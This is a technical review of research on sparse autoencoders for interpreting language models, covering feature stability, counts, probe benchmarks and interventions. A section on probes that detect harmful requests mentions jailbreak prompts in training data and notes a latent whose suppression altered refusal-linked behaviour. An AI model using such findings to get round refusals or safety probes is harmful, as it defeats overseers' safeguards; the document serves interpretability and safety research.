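Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly. If many latents crowd onto one manifold, their decoder columns should nearly coincide with their neighbours'. Few did in the Gemma 2 SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE where they checked these neighbours, the neighbours were dead. This rules out heavy tiling of circles and other low-dimensional shapes. It is weaker evidence against tiling of higher-dimensional shapes, because 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions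 are typically about 20° from their nearest neighbour, a cosine of only 0.94.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a few manifolds do not take up most of the latents. But it does not show that each latent represents a different feature, because an SAE can use extra latents in other ways.

### New latents in wider dictionaries

A latent that appears only in a wider SAE may be novel, meaning it captures something the narrower SAE missed. It may also result from splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. For example, a latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra, geometry and statistics. Leask and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases by moving latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. Some improved the reconstruction when added, so they were novel, while others could only replace existing latents.

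Both kinds occur, so neither the total number of latents nor the increase is a count of new features. Measurement alone also cannot determine whether the latents produced by splitting correspond to separate features in the model or to combinations of features. If a model represents "algebra" along a separate direction, the narrower SAE's latent for mathematics was too coarse. If the model stores only "mathematics" and a few properties that vary within it, the latent for algebra is a combination, like the latent for "red triangle". The wider SAE could have the lower loss in both cases.

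Adding latents does not always improve reconstruction. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced activations of Qwen3-1.7B with SAE reconstructions and measured how well the model still worked. On the outputs of attention layers, SAEs with 65,000 latents were less reliable than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0. The researchers suggested feature splitting as a possible cause but did not test it.

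### Latents that another run does not find

If latents matched stored features, two SAEs trained on the same layer should find mostly the same ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. Counting two latents as the same if their decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, they found that a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time. Pooling two of these SAEs would therefore yield roughly 20,500 distinct latents. Further seeds would add more, so the size of the pool depends on how many SAEs a researcher trains.

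The average combines many latents that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable latents hurt reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

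The unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and largely the same part in every run, so they were not just noise. Different seeds seem to divide the same region differently, much as four latents in a plane can be rotated and still reconstruct it equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic features confined to a few dimensions, where the SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual features. An unstable latent can therefore indicate that real features are nearby, but it doesn't show how many there are.

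Feature stability across seeds depends strongly on sparsity. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from three random seeds at each of three sparsity levels on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents had a match in both other seeds when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active, and 3% when 256 were active. Most latents in the SAEs with 256 active were dead, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable.

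These shares may be too high for the two sparser settings because every seed used the same data order, which Lim and colleagues think makes matching easier. They also checked that latents matched by direction had similar activity, and at these two settings the typical correlation was 0.90, compared with almost zero for the next most similar latent in the other SAE.

The amount of training data matters even when reconstruction hardly changes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The researchers counted a latent as matched only if its encoder row and decoder column both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

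| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents matched | ReLU latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

With 25 or 50 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but more than half of their latents had no close counterpart in the reference. Comparing reconstruction alone would have missed this difference. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same initial weights. Independent initial weights might have produced fewer matches.

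Even if every run learned the same latents, those latents might not be true features. When L0 is too small, mixtures of correlated features can have a lower loss than the true features, so every run could learn the same mixture.

### Estimates for a whole layer

Two recent papers nevertheless put a number on individual layers. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start from how an SAE's total activity divides among its latents. If latent i accounts for a share sᵢ of the total, the "effective" number of features is

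exp(−s₁ log s₁ − s₂ log s₂ − …)

The measure equals 1,000 when a thousand latents have equal shares of the activity. If one latent accounts for half the activity and the other 999 divide the rest equally, it drops to 63. The measure therefore describes how evenly the activity is spread, and rare features hardly affect it.

Bereska and colleagues interpret the number as the fewest neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this does not follow. In the example with one dominant latent, 1,000 features could not all have perpendicular directions in 63 dimensions. The entropy in the formula limits how compactly one can encode a sequence of symbols, which is a different problem from storing many values at once.

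The count has better support as a relative measure. On small networks that compressed 20 known features into 5 neurons, the values computed from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. On another artificial task, the count levelled off as the dictionary widened if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing under a weak penalty. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing layers or networks under identical SAE settings rather than relying on the absolute number.

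The paper gives two different counts of effective features for one early layer of Pythia-70M, 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. About 21,000 latents in that layer were active at some point. The layer has 512 neurons, so the caption's count is about 20 per neuron, as the caption states, and the text's count is about 11.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimate that each dimension of Pythia-410M supports about 27 features. They wanted to predict how well a narrower model can learn to imitate a wider one. Their formula for the number of features per dimension is

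m/d = 1/(p log(1/p))

where p is the chance that a feature is active. Since p = k/m, it can be rearranged to

d = k log(m/k)

This is the compressed-sensing formula for sparse optimisation with its unknown constant set to 1. Sarkar and Deka set k to the L0 of an SAE with 32,768 latents and m to its number of live latents. At layer 12 these were 218.3 and 28,665, which gives 1,065 dimensions and 26.9 features per dimension. The arithmetic is right, but both inputs depend on how they trained the SAE. Four times as many live latents at the same L0 would have given 84 features per dimension. Half the L0 with the original number of live latents would have given 47.

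The formula cannot be a general limit on storage. When every feature is always active (p = 1), the logarithm is zero and the result is infinite, not one feature per dimension as Sarkar and Deka write. The formula's lowest value, at p of about 37%, is 2.7 features per dimension, so it would allow superposition at any level of activity. It only describes what is enough for sparse optimisation, although they present it as the most that d dimensions can represent. Two dimensions per active feature, or 437 dimensions at layer 12, already make every sparse combination distinct.

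Sarkar and Deka also state that capacity grows exponentially with sparsity. When p falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the formula's value rises less than sevenfold, from 22 to 145. For a fixed p, the number of features grows only in proportion to d.

The L0 at layer 8 is also uncertain. The table of measurements gives 234.9, but the text gives about 7,400. The larger figure would raise the required width from 1,147 to about 10,600 dimensions and lower the estimate from 27 features per dimension to 3.

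To test their theory, Sarkar and Deka trained five models, none wider than Pythia-410M, to imitate it. After they adjusted the scale and added a constant, their predictions explained 99.3% of the variation in the remaining loss. But a simple power law in the width, fitted to the same five points, explained 99.8%, so the results do not single out their formula. According to the formula, the narrowest model, with 128 dimensions, had lost 88% of the features. But linear probes could still detect all six properties tested, including "is in French" and "is a question", about as accurately as in Pythia-410M.

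## What probe benchmarks show about sparse autoencoders

Researchers who don't know a model's true features can still score an SAE by checking whether its latents detect properties that people have named. If an SAE has found the feature "mentions a living room", a classifier that uses only a few of its latents should identify the texts that mention one.

### How sparse probing works

Suppose researchers have 1,000 sentences, half of which mention a living room. To run a sparse probe, they

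1. run the language model on every sentence and record the activation at one layer, often at the last token
2. pass each activation through the SAE's encoder to get its latents
3. compare each latent's average on the training sentences with and without a living room, and keep the few latents that differ most
4. train a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) on those latents alone
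5. test it on new sentences and compare it with a probe trained on the raw activations.

The score is either accuracy or the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Even with a perfect SAE, a sparse probe might not beat the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe's output is already a weighted sum of all the feature values, and the sparse probe would use a few of these values without interference. Removing the interference helps little when a feature is strong and labels are plentiful. In the earlier example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, projecting activations onto a feature's own direction gives an AUC above 0.9999 despite the interference. The sparse probe also has fewer weights to learn, so it should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable.

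A high score from one latent shows only that the latent correlates with the label in these texts. The latent might match a stored feature, a combination such as "red triangle", or a cue that happens to accompany the label. A classifier that uses several latents can also compute a property that no single latent matches. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, the rule a + b > 1.5 computes "a and b". A low score may mean that the SAE missed the feature, but it may also mean that the model does not store the property at that layer, that the property depends on more features than the probe can use, or that the labels are wrong.

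### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

The broadest comparison comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, ranging from whether a sentence contains "living room" to whether a headline ran on the front page. They used published SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, and trained probes on 16 or 128 latents at a time. Since they expected SAEs to help where an ordinary probe struggles, they made the task harder in four ways:

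- **Scarce data:** they trained on as few as 2 examples and at most 1,024.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- **Wrong labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Unfamiliar texts:** on eight datasets, they tested the probes on altered texts, such as translations.

The competing methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all using raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them, and measured the change in test AUC. This avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test set. Validation scores are misleading when labels are wrong or texts are unfamiliar, so in those cases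 they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any condition. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and ended up with a slightly lower average AUC. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage with scarce data or unbalanced classes either, and logistic regression performed better on unfamiliar texts. The main results held on Llama-3.1-8B. Eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 showed a slight improvement over time, but it was not statistically significant.

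Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage on one biology dataset for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could learn which tokens to weight most. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but these percentages match 9, 1 and 4 wins out of 46, so each reflects only a few wins.

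### What the best latents detected

Individual latents sometimes did very well. One detected "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent may still match a stored feature, since the model could have a direction for only the English phrase. In that case, the French translation tests for a broader concept than the one the latent represents.

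Other high scores came from incidental cues in the data. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated AI-written from human-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent separated news stories by topic with an AUC of about 0.99 on three datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was detecting text length.

Wrong labels can also lower a latent's score. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent had an AUC of only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that the dataset listed as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. Where the two labels differed, the latent matched the majority label more often than logistic regression did, although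 both methods were about equally accurate overall.

Kantamneni and colleagues noted that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and they did not present their results as a judgment on SAEs in general. A reader of their forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that probes on even an ideal SAE could do worse than probes on raw activations. The main experiments used the same layer of the model for every dataset, and the model might not store the relevant feature there. It might not store some properties at any layer, such as whether one sentence follows logically from another. A probe on raw activations could still do fairly well by combining many weakly related features, but a sparse probe could use only a few of them. Another commenter agreed that using a fixed layer somewhat favoured the probes on raw activations, but doubted that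 it made much difference.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a narrower but more demanding test. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful user requests. They expected a sparse probe to rely on the few relevant concepts and therefore to classify unfamiliar requests more accurately than an ordinary probe.

The training data combined harmful and harmless requests from two public collections. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for its word count. For the out-of-distribution test, Smith and colleagues used 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were not in the training data.

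A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect even on this test. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and the table shows how much lower these probes scored.

| | Training | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop with the original SAE's reconstructions | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
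| Drop with an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A single latent could not fit the training data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Probes with up to about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests and clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

A probe on the reconstruction can use every active latent, so a limit on the number of latents does not explain its drop of 0.04 to 0.05. The reconstructions had lost information, but this made little difference on familiar requests, probably because other cues were enough.

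Smith and colleagues offered several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Its latents may also represent misleading cues just as well as relevant ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the relevant ones.

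The linear probe's success does not show whether the model stores harmful intent as a feature, because a linear probe can also detect properties that a model does not store. The probe's score was also nearly perfect, so the SAE could have beaten it only slightly. After the experiment, Smith and colleagues said they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

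The SAE had also helped the linear probe by revealing flaws in the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the same cues and done worse on unfamiliar requests.

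The team nevertheless moved away from basic SAE research, citing its own negative results and similar ones from other groups. It still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

### Training without learning the directions

A benchmark score is more informative if a deliberately bad SAE scores much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested for this gap in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after an experiment on synthetic data, where they could check the features directly.

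The experiment used 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each SAE had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent of the BatchTopK SAE.

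In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The recovered features make up a larger share of feature occurrences, because in this distribution the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of occurrences and the most common 43% for about 99%.

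This test was hard because k log(m/k) is about 102, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. Even with the true dictionary, a decoder might not have found the codes reliably. But TopK succeeded when features were equally common, which shows that an SAE could learn the directions.

The other designs' failure may depend on how the researchers trained them. Korznikov and colleagues tried all four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, where TopK matched the true directions best and Matryoshka worst. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on the same data, Matryoshka was the best design. The two groups used different measures, but such a large reversal suggests that training settings matter a lot.

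For the tests on language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained normal SAEs and three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary consists of random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, while its thresholds and the dictionary learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction starts out random and may move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.

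The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Causal editing measures whether replacing latents can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe accuracy, 1 latent | Probe accuracy, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
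| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also came close on automatic interpretability, scoring 0.88 against the trained SAE's 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which overstates the result. No single baseline came close on every measure. The paper's headline figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Across models, layers and designs, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three seeds each are too few for the remaining comparisons to show that the baselines and trained SAEs were equally good.

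The frozen decoder is also a weak control for probing, because a probe uses the latents' values, which come from the encoder, and that version's encoder was fully trained. The frozen encoder is the better control. It scored lower but still had nearly two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, whether the probe used one latent or five.

A wide SAE can score well above chance without having learned a matching feature, because it has many random directions to choose from. Suppose that the averages of two classes are 12 standard deviations apart and that activations vary equally in every direction. A linear probe then makes almost no mistakes. The best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with the line between the two averages. Along that direction, the averages are still 1.1 standard deviations apart, so a threshold classifies about 71% of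 texts correctly. A score of this size for a broad label, such as a text's topic, is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has learned a matching feature.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can still move its directions toward features. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has almost no chance of reaching a given feature's exact direction under this limit, but every latent can partly align with it. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the possible alignment to about 0.3, one-latent probing scores fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing scores from 0.728 to 0.681. Partial alignment therefore does not fully explain the high scores.

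The comparison shows that these scores alone are not enough to establish that an SAE has found stored features, but it does not show that trained SAEs failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setting was simple, since restricted TopK SAEs also scored well on the language model. But if the benchmarks cannot distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, they cannot show that TopK's advantage has disappeared.

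*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a similar check on the language model itself. In many settings, SAEs had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether they were trained on a randomly initialised model or a trained one. A random network's activations still depend on the words in the text, so a latent can follow a recognisable pattern of words even though the network has learned nothing.

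### How reliable the benchmark is

Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE evaluations by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin checked six of SAEBench's measures. They include automatic interpretability, the causal editing test and two forms of sparse probing, one with 5 datasets and a later one with the 113 from Kantamneni and colleagues.

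The remaining two measure how well researchers can change a probe's output by setting latents to zero. In spurious correlation removal, they train a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then zero the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they zero the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and check that probes for other professions still work.

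Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The table shows how much the scores from two single runs must differ before the difference is unlikely to be just noise.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
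| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A new targeted probe perturbation score would therefore have to be nearly double the average to count as an improvement. Korznikov and colleagues' trained and frozen-decoder SAEs differ by 0.029 when the probe uses one latent, and that gap would also be too small to trust if it came from single runs.

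Chanin also found that two scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, declined during training when 500 latents were removed, as if the SAEs were getting worse. Chanin then trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the versions by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sparse probing with 113 datasets, and one came from causal editing. On several others, including one-latent probing with 5 datasets, each seed favoured a different version, so a researcher who ran the benchmark once would have chosen the best version largely by luck.

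For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their benchmark scores with their true quality. With 10 latents removed, targeted probe perturbation had no correlation with quality. Spurious correlation removal had a rank correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but it gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the rank correlation for spurious correlation removal fell to −0.64. Chanin advises against using either measure.

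Sparse probing scores tracked dictionary quality best. For single features common enough for the SAEs to learn, the scores had a rank correlation with dictionary quality of 0.49 to 0.76, depending on how many latents the probe used. Chanin also tested combinations of features, because a label such as "is the letter L" might correspond to "is a capital L or a small l" in the model. With 16 latents, the correlation for combinations of learnable features was 0.87. A better dictionary therefore also makes it easier to compute properties that no single latent matches.

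The score is less useful for judging whether the right latents are active. For single features and 16 latents, its correlation with the F1 score was −0.22. The classifier learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that is active too often lowers the SAE's score only a little.

The score can also be nearly perfect when the dictionary is poor. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine between latents and true features was only 0.56 to 0.79. A latent can be active on the right inputs even if it points well away from the feature's direction, and the classifier can combine several imperfect latents.

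### Features that nobody has labelled

All these benchmarks start from properties that people have already named. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks with known concepts and that SAEs remain promising for discovering unknown ones. For example, researchers might use them to find unexpected causes of bias in a model or new predictors of a patient's health.

Labeled datasets also test only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. Choosing the best single latent for each of 113 datasets tests at most 113, which is less than 0.1% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000. Even perfect scores would not show how many of the others match features. Such a benchmark can therefore show that an SAE misses important concepts, but not how many features it has found.

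The probing studies contain some evidence that SAEs can help researchers discover unexpected cues in data. SAE latents picked out question marks in the harmless requests and full stops in the AI-written texts, though nobody had specified these cues in advance. Smith and colleagues were not sure that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the full stops without an SAE, by running their logistic regression over more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at the tokens it scored highest. They thought this method might not work when a misleading cue is only the second or third strongest, whereas an SAE can show several cues separately. They also found the SAE much easier to use, because public tools already provide descriptions of its latents.

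A latent can help find a useful pattern without matching a stored feature. If all the harmful examples in a dataset mentioned red triangles, a latent for "red triangle" would reveal the problem even if the model stored only "red" and "triangle" as separate features.

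## Interventions and weights as tests of stored features

Researchers can test whether a model stores and uses a property by changing the activation and observing how the output changes, or by examining the weights that write and read the activation. Accurate predictions alone are not enough to show this.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, each of which needs different evidence.

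| Level | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activation | A probe that beats a baseline |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the value to within a stated error | An accurate probe of that kind |
| 3. Identification | The feature's direction is known, apart from its sign and length | A comparison with known directions, or a proof that the data determine them |
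| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | A run of the model on SAE reconstructions |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Ablation (removing the feature) or steering (adding it) |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | New interventions that match the predictions |

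An SAE that passes one level may still fail those below it. An SAE with 2d latents along the positive and negative axes reconstructs every activation exactly, so it passes level 4 without identifying any feature. Even an exact match to the original output therefore gives little information about individual latents.

In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers added harmful intent to the questions. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. This is level 5 evidence that the latent affects accuracy on these questions, but the researchers did not test broadly for side effects.

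In the other experiment, a language model had to predict which of several similar latents would steer a given prompt. Predictions were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The model scored 0.446 when given descriptions of when each latent was active and which words it promoted. Adding the latents' connections to later layers improved the score to 0.355, but the predictions were still far from reliable.

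Level 3 is the closest of the six levels to storage, though not the same, because a stored feature has its own direction. A stored feature fails level 5 if no later layer uses it. A property can also pass level 5 without being stored, because changing the features that determine it changes the property too.

### Editing a sentence's names

Interventions are easiest to judge on a task where researchers already know which properties matter. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences like "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Anna". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved and three properties they use: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and the order in which the names first appear.

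Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these properties. The vector for "the recipient is Anna" is the average activation over sentences with that recipient, minus the average over all sentences. To reconstruct an activation, they added the three vectors for its properties to the overall average.

They ran three tests on this dictionary and on SAEs:

- **Sufficiency:** does the model still prefer the right name when reconstructions replace the activations?
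- **Necessity:** does the preference disappear when they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error?
- **Control:** can they change one property by removing one latent and adding another? They compared the model's next word with its answer when they inserted the activation from a sentence that really had the new property.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. Plain ReLU SAEs trained on the task's sentences did well on sufficiency and necessity but much worse on control. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary on control, as did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how large it is. An SAE with random, frozen decoder directions did much worse. The control test therefore distinguishes learned directions from random ones better than some of the benchmark scores discussed earlier.

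The task-specific TopK SAEs had an advantage because they used exactly three active latents, one for each property. Plain SAEs trained on general web text did worse on all three tests, although Shi and colleagues note that the researchers tuned them less. Makelov and colleagues also tried a task in which a 33-million-parameter model had to recall an animal and a sport from a short story. With SAEs trained on the model's general training data, exchanging up to eight latents did not match the effect of the supervised vectors.

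An SAE could allow accurate control without separating the properties. If it had one latent for every combination of recipient, repeated name and order, swapping one latent for another would replace the whole activation. Such an SAE would need about 100,000 latents, more than any in the study had. Smaller SAEs could still have this problem in part, so Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

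The researchers tested interpretability by matching each latent to the property, or combination of properties, that best predicted when it was active. Many latents had an F1 score above 0.8, but SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. In one attention head, both names affected the output about equally, yet SAEs had latents with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the recipient names and at most 10% of the repeated names. The recipient's vectors were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. An SAE can therefore miss features that matter to the output because other features have larger values.

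Finding a supervised vector for a feature does not prove that the model stores that feature either. Suppose the activation is au + bv, where a and b are independent binary features, each active with probability p. The average activation when both are active, minus the overall average, is (1 − p)(u + v). The supervised method would therefore produce a vector for "a and b" even though the model has no separate direction for it.

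### Matching a direction without responding to it

A latent's decoder column can match a feature's direction even if the latent never responds to the feature. Bal (2026) tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* on a network with 288 parameters, which compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs. Training dropped the 10 least important features, leaving 22.

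Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and paired each feature with the latent whose decoder column was most similar. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between the feature and that column was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone and set its latent to zero. In a separate test, Bal turned the latent on when the feature was absent.

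The better SAE had four active latents and recovered all 22 features by the cosine measure. But two of the paired latents, with cosines above 0.999, never fired when their features were present, so setting them to zero had no effect. Over all the recovered pairs, the median ablation changed the target feature's output about 134 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

A deliberately worse SAE had 13 active latents. Of all 22 pairs, 17 showed no causal effect. The abstract reports this as up to 77% of recovered features, but only one of the 17 had passed the cosine test. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter numerical settings, 18 features passed the test, and the latents for 3 of them never fired. In the original runs, only about 11% of features had passed on average, so the results for this SAE depend heavily on the training run.

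Both silent latents in the better SAE came from pairs of features with opposite directions, like the two that shared one dimension at the start of this report. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so both features in a pair matched the same latent, which could fire for only one of them. Forcing the latent to a negative value still strongly raised the other feature's output, so a latent that cannot detect a feature may still be useful for changing it.

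Other latents in the SAE probably responded to these two features, and the matching method picked the wrong ones. The SAE could have had another latent pointing the opposite way, as the one-dimensional SAE did. If the features' directions have length 1 and no latent responded to either feature, the squared error would be about 0.03, three times the average that Bal reports for SAEs with these settings.

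Bal also tested a published SAE on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, such as astronomy and law. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5 to a direction estimated from 16 prompts, and one of those latents never fired. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion (1 in 7) is 0.4% to 58%. The test checked only the last token of each prompt, so a latent that fired only on an earlier word, such as "telescope", would have counted as silent.

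### What interventions on "a and b" would show

Suppose again that the activation is au + bv, with u and v perpendicular and of length 1. A probe can read "a and b" along u + v, although the model does not store it. Removing the activation's component along this direction leaves

((a − b)/2)(u − v)

When only a is active, the intervention lowers the reading of a from 1 to ½ and the reading of b from 0 to −½. When both are active, it lowers both readings to 0. The intervention removes any behaviour that depends on the combination, but only by changing the two stored features.

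Steering can be just as misleading. Adding u + v to an activation with neither feature sets both readings, a and b, to 1. If the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1), its output rises from 0 to 1, as it would for an input with both features. The model may then behave as if the text were a question in French, although it stores only the features "is a question" and "is in French".

Ablating an SAE latent can look even more convincing. A latent for the combination may have the value √2 · ReLU(a + b − 1) and a decoder column along u + v. Setting this latent to zero has no effect when only one feature is active, but removes both features from the activation when both are active. A researcher who checked only which texts were affected would find an effect on French questions and no others. To notice the problem, they would have to check whether the model still recognises those texts as French and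 as questions. Bal's main tests presented one feature at a time, so they could not reveal this.

If the model also stores the combination, the activation is

x = au + bv + (ab)w

If w is perpendicular to u and v, removing the component along w leaves the readings of a and b unchanged. Adding w to an activation with neither feature might trigger behaviour specific to the combination. If the model did not store the combination and no later weights read w, neither change would affect the output.

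The researcher first has to find w. When a and b are rare, the average difference between inputs with and without the combination points approximately along u + v + w, whose cosine with w is only 0.58. Removing that direction would again damage a and b, even though the model stores the combination. Damage to the component features therefore does not show that a combination is readable but not stored.

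The earlier method of subtracting the best linear estimate from a and b solves this problem in the simple case. It leaves

(a − p)(b − p)w

which lies entirely along w. The researcher can then intervene on w alone. This works only if the researcher knows which component features to subtract, and a real activation contains many others.

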